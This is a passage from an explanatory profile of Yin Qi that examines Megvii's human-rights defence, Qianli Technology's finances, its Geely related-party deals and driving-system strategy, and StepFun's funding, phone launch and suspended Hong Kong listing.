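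Megvii still has a reasonable defence. Human Rights Watch withdrew its central claim about the company, the US government never published its evidence, and by Megvii's account its revenue from Xinjiang had stopped before the Entity List decision. Police also use face recognition against ordinary crime. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that Megvii's technology had led to about 10,000 arrests, but didn't say what they were for. And Megvii published its principles when China had no general data-protection law, so it was promising more than the law required.

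But this defence doesn't account for the 2018 test. A firm rule against ethnic classification would have addressed the test directly, and Megvii could have adopted one without knowing anything about its customers. Yin was well placed to push for one, since he ran the company and the three founders together probably controlled most of the votes. The principles published under him included no such rule, which is the best reason to doubt that they were as real as he told investors.

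Yin's statements from 2019 and 2020 are about face recognition and data, so they are weak evidence of his views on the safety of large models or the risk of losing control of them. Those views matter more now that he chairs StepFun.

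## What is Yin doing at Qianli Technology and StepFun?

Yin is trying to link a developer of large AI models with the machines that will run them. StepFun develops the models and has made a phone since July 2026. Qianli makes cars and motorcycles and writes assisted-driving software, which steers, brakes and accelerates a car while the driver supervises. The assisted-driving business has grown fast, but most of its orders come from Geely, the carmaker that also supplied much of its staff. Both companies have been preparing to list in Hong Kong, but Reuters reported in December that StepFun had halted its attempt.

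### Why cars and phones

In interviews in 2025 and 2026, Yin argued that AI needs a business that pays for it, and that developers should build their models into cars and phones, an approach he calls "AI plus devices". He had similarly concluded at Megvii that only high-return industries could support face recognition. Large models are harder to fund because they cost far more to train, and customers who use them over the internet can quickly switch to a cheaper one. A carmaker that has designed a system into a car can't switch so easily. It also pays for the system in each vehicle, and the cars can send back recordings that help improve the next version.

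On the day he became StepFun's chairman, Yin posted pictures of Jarvis, the AI butler from the Iron Man films, and Bumblebee, the Transformers robot that turns into a car. The Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao reported that the caption was about giving machines an AI soul. The drawback of making devices is that the company also has to withstand weak device sales, and Qianli's car sales have fallen sharply in 2026.

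### The stake in Lifan

Qianli began as Lifan, a car and motorcycle maker in Chongqing that went through a bankruptcy restructuring in 2020. Geely and Chongqing state investors then took it over. In July 2024, four months before he became chairman, Yin agreed to buy 19.91% of the company for 2.43 billion yuan.

Yin bought his stake at a price that valued Qianli Technology at about 12.2 billion yuan. By June 2026, its market value had risen to 40.96 billion yuan (文, 2026, *千里科技子公司拟2591万元收购融合雷达商融感科技 标的公司截至一季度末净资产为负*). If Yin still held the full stake, it was worth about 8.2 billion yuan, more than three times what he paid.

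Mercedes-Benz agreed to buy 3% of Qianli Technology in September 2025. Young, writing for the financial newsletter Bamboo Works, puts the price at 1.34 billion yuan, 25% below the market price. That valued the whole company at nearly 45 billion yuan, more than it was worth the following June. Yin said the two companies would work together very closely, and DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, lists driving and in-car systems as the areas of cooperation. Young calls the purchase an important vote of confidence but points out that Geely is also a major partner of Mercedes-Benz, which was probably a factor.

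### Geely as owner, customer and supplier

Geely, whose brands include Volvo and Zeekr, has more influence over Qianli than Yin's title suggests. Young put the combined holding of Geely and its founder, Li Shufu, at about 30% of the Shanghai-listed shares in late 2025. According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, the controlling shareholder is the Manjianghong fund, which has money from both Geely and the Chongqing government. Geely also accounted for 30% to 40% of Qianli's revenue over the three years before the first Hong Kong filing, and for about 30% of its purchases, including car parts and kits for assembly.

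Geely then gave Qianli most of its assisted-driving engineers. In August 2025 it merged Zeekr's assisted-driving team, Megvii's driving unit and some staff from Geely's research institute into a Qianli subsidiary with about 2,000 researchers. Gui Shengyue, chief executive of Geely's listed car company, said Geely wanted to build "a second Huawei" with Qianli. Huawei sells driving systems to several carmakers, so the comparison implies that Qianli would have customers well beyond Geely.

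In September 2026, a year after Zeekr's engineers moved over, the subsidiary agreed to pay Zeekr 34.4 million yuan for 265 pieces of electronic equipment and three unfinished test facilities. The price looks fair on paper, since it equals an outside appraisal plus 13% sales tax, and two directors with ties to the seller did not vote. Qianli's notice to shareholders reports 85 non-routine deals with the same related party in twelve months, worth 69.9 million yuan in total. These sums are small for Qianli, but minority shareholders have to trust that the prices in so many deals are fair.

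An earlier purchase looks less straightforward. In June 2026 the same subsidiary agreed to pay 25.9 million yuan for Ronggan, a maker of radar sensors that had lost 16.6 million yuan in 2025 and ended the year with liabilities greater than its assets. A fund linked to Qianli's vice-chairman, Bao Yi, held 12% of Ronggan but was due to receive 7.12 million yuan, or 27% of the price, according to 文. Venture investors often have a contractual right to be paid before other owners, which may explain the difference. Qianli said it was buying Ronggan so that it could develop the radar and the driving software together, much as Megvii had done with its cameras.

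### Do the figures support the strategy?

Qianli's revenue reached almost exactly 10 billion yuan in 2025, up 42%. The results for 2026, here in millions of yuan, are weaker in the third quarter than in the first half:

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Change on a year earlier | Net profit for Qianli's shareholders | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 5,120 | +22.4% | 78 | 1,121 |
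| July–September | 2,591 | −6.2% | −2 | 746 |
| January–September | 7,711 | +11.0% | 77 | 1,867 |

The half-year revenue and profit come from IT之家's *千里科技：子公司拟 3443.88 万元购买极氪智能驾驶相关资产* (2026), the nine-month figures from Yicai, and the third-quarter figures from the financial site CFi. The first-half research figure is the nine-month figure minus the third-quarter one.

Assisted driving brought in 1.235 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or 24.3% of revenue from Qianli's main businesses. It had brought in nothing in the first half of 2025 and only 350 million yuan in that whole year. Part of the increase is due to accounting, because Qianli didn't include the driving subsidiary in its accounts until the fourth quarter of 2025. Geely had also been paying for much of the same work in-house before it moved the engineers. The revenue shows that Geely now buys its driving systems from Qianli,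 but it is much weaker evidence of demand from anyone else.

Sing Tao reports that Qianli had an operating loss of 64.3 million yuan in the first half of 2026, while IT之家 reports a net profit of 78 million. Both can be right, because the net profit counts only the part that belongs to Qianli's shareholders, and the driving subsidiary has other owners who bear some of its losses. Sing Tao also gives an operating profit of 64.3 million for the first half of 2025. That figure looks doubtful, since it is almost the same size as the 2026 loss and Young, working from the Hong Kong filing, found an overall loss of 116 million for the same half of 2025.

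Research spending is the main reason to expect more losses. It roughly quadrupled in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of the driving subsidiary, and equalled 24% of revenue. CFi's later summary of analysts' reports is much more optimistic. It says gross margin rose 18.3 percentage points to 25.5% and relays forecasts that net profit will grow from 117 million yuan in 2026 to almost 1.2 billion in 2028. But gross margin excludes research spending, the largest cost of writing driving software, so it makes a company like Qianli look more profitable than it is.

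Meanwhile the old business is shrinking. Qianli sold 6,252 cars in September 2026, half as many as a year earlier, and only 235 were electric or plug-in hybrids, a fall of 95%. Over nine months, total car sales fell by a milder 8%, and higher exports helped margins. Sing Tao describes cars and motorcycles as an important source of the company's profit and cash. If that is right, Yin's "business that pays" is still partly the vehicle business he inherited from Lifan.

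### Customers outside Geely

Qianli aims to have its main driving system in 1 million to 1.3 million cars by the end of 2026 and in about 3 million by the end of 2027. Sing Tao put the installed total at 530,000 cars across 19 models by August, while CFi put it at more than a million across 16 models by September. The total can't have doubled in a month, so CFi's figure most likely includes other versions of the system that Geely had already fitted.

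Sing Tao says the great majority of the cars belong to Geely's own brands. The new orders in CFi's summary include one from Volvo, which is also a Geely brand. CFi's earlier note says Qianli raised its limits for deals with related parties by nearly 1 billion yuan to cover technology and data services. That suggests its next phase of growth will also come largely from inside the group.

The best prospect outside Geely is BAIC, a state-owned carmaker in Beijing. In May 2026 Qianli and BAIC announced a joint brand, Pallade, with cars priced between 200,000 and 400,000 yuan and production due to start in the second half of the year. An industry source told Sing Tao that Huawei, Momenta and DeepRoute were already well-established suppliers, and questioned whether other carmakers would pick one so close to Geely. A rival would have to share its plans for future cars with a company that Geely partly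 owns.

On 27 November IT之家 reported that Yin had told investors Qianli would focus on two or three leading carmakers. Qianli would join them when they first define a car and help design the driving software and the hardware, including chips and sensors. Yin gave Geely as the model for these partnerships and said Qianli and Geely were standardising hardware across brands so that engineers would not have to repeat work.

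This plan makes sense for a company with a limited number of engineers, and it fits his argument that software and hardware belong together. But it is hard to reconcile with Qianli's stated aim of becoming the world's largest supplier of driving systems, unless the two or three customers are enormous. Geely is one of them, so Qianli needs only one or two more, but it has not yet shown that it can win even one on a large scale.

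Yin's most ambitious target is for robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver. In September 2025 he said Qianli would have every part of that business in place within 18 months, or by about March 2027. The longer-term goal was to operate more than 1,000 vehicles in each of ten cities. There is no evidence yet of anything near that scale.

### Qianli's Hong Kong listing

Qianli's shares already trade in Shanghai, so a Hong Kong listing would be its second. It first applied on 16 October 2025. Young criticised the filing, counting nearly 200 mentions of AI although the company had no revenue from its AI products. He also complained that it included almost nothing about the new chairman, whom he called "somewhat mysterious". The 2026 draft does cover Yin's degrees and his career at Megvii.

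Qianli filed that second application in the spring of 2026, hoping to raise about $1 billion. On 23 June it told investors that work on the listing was going to plan, according to 钛媒体's *千里科技：公司H股IPO相关工作正按计划有序推进*. Under the six-month limit that ended Megvii's application in 2020, an April filing would have lapsed in October. The financial site Cnfol explained in another company's case that a lapse doesn't end a listing plan. Applicants often file again with newer accounts.

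By 5 December 2026 there was no public sign of a hearing, an approval or a third application. 钛媒体's *科大智能再次递表港交所，谋求“A+H”双平台* (2026) identifies the one company that filed in the week of 19 October as an industrial-equipment maker, so it was not Qianli. The listing is probably still pending, but the falling car sales and the third-quarter loss will make it harder to sell.

### StepFun

Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft executive, founded StepFun in Shanghai in 2023. Yin was close to the company before he had a formal post there, because Qianli was working with it on AI for cars. It is unclear how much he had invested or how far he shaped its decisions in those years.

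Yin became chairman of StepFun on 26 January 2026, the same day the company announced a funding round of more than 5 billion yuan. According to Sing Tao, it was the largest round for a Chinese developer of large models in twelve months. Some reports give the amount as 50 billion because they mistranslated "50 yi"; one yi is 100 million. Yin took charge of strategy and technical direction, while Jiang still runs the company as chief executive. Their jobs overlap, because at a company that trains large models, choosing what to train next is also the biggest spending decision.

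In May the Taiwanese financial site Anue reported that StepFun was about to close a round of nearly $2.5 billion (about 17 billion yuan), more than the $2 billion its rival Moonshot AI had just raised. Tencent invested for the third time, and the Hong Kong government's investment company, HKIC, joined for the first time. Together the two rounds came to more than 20 billion yuan, over twice the roughly 9 billion that Megvii raised in its three largest rounds.

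StepFun showed its first phone, the STEPX Neo, on 13 July, along with an operating system called Step AOS and an assistant called Amoo. StepFun designed the system around AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for the user, such as making a booking across several apps. An ordinary phone assistant often can't finish such tasks because it can't control other companies' apps, whereas an agent built into the operating system can have wider access. StepFun described the system as the first of its kind in the world.

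The phone is the most direct and the riskiest test of "AI plus devices". StepFun has to compete with companies that sell tens of millions of handsets a year and might otherwise buy its models. Sales figures would be better evidence than the launch of whether the approach works, but none have come out. In September StepFun followed the phone with Step 5 Preview, an early version of its next large model.

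### One chairman for both companies

In April 2026 StepFun and Qianli agreed to jointly build a foundation model for driving. They criticized existing systems for separating the "brain" from the "body". One model may interpret the scene while another program plans the car's movements, and information gets lost between them. The partners want to train a single model to handle everything from camera images to steering. StepFun would contribute its experience with large models, and Qianli would contribute its engineers and the data from cars on the road. It is not clear what Qianli pays StepFun or who owns the finished model.

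Those terms matter because Yin chairs both companies. A high price benefits StepFun's investors at the expense of Qianli's shareholders, and a low price does the reverse. Shanghai's listing rules offer some protection. Qianli treats Zeekr's research company as a related party partly because one of Qianli's directors is that company's legal representative, and sharing a chairman should bring StepFun under the same rules. Yin would then be unable to vote on such deals as a Qianli director. The rules don't determine how he divides his time between the companies or which one gets to use a new idea first.

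Critics have mostly objected to the scale of the plan. Sing Tao calls the two chairmanships a gamble on two fronts, and says admirers have nicknamed Yin "China's Musk" for combining AI with cars. Unlike Elon Musk, though, Yin depends on another carmaker for customers and engineers.

Zhao Ming, former head of the phone maker Honor, joined Qianli as co-chairman in 2026 to oversee the commercial side, leaving Yin to concentrate on AI strategy. Yin still answers for the company's results, and 千里科技's *关于召开2026年第三季度业绩说明会的公告* (2026) lists him first among the executives due to take investors' questions on 23 November.

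### The halted StepFun listing

StepFun had been preparing to list in Hong Kong since at least April 2026, when Reuters reported that it was dismantling its offshore corporate structure. On 24 November the Communist Party's anti-corruption body announced that it was investigating Chen Jining, the party chief of Shanghai, for suspected serious violations of discipline and law. On 4 December Reuters reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that StepFun and Infinigence AI, which supplies computing power to AI developers, had suspended their Hong Kong listings soon after the announcement.

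The link to StepFun is public money from Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, one of the city's main investment firms, which backed both companies. Securities regulators are now reviewing technology investments connected with Chen. He was president of Tsinghua before entering politics, and Shanghai investors called him "Principal Chen" because he supported start-ups founded by the university's graduates. StepFun's chairman is one such graduate. But one source told Reuters that almost every AI company in Shanghai had sought Chen's help, so StepFun's connection to him is not unusual.

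Reuters did not establish any wrongdoing by StepFun. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics told Reuters that when a corruption case brings down an official, investigators look at every big project the official was involved in. The review could therefore delay StepFun's listing for a long time even if it ends without any finding against the company. Qianli is less exposed because its state backing comes from Chongqing. StepFun raised a lot of money in 2026 and can probably afford to wait, though Reuters's sources expect the review to make fundraising harder for Shanghai's technology companies generally.
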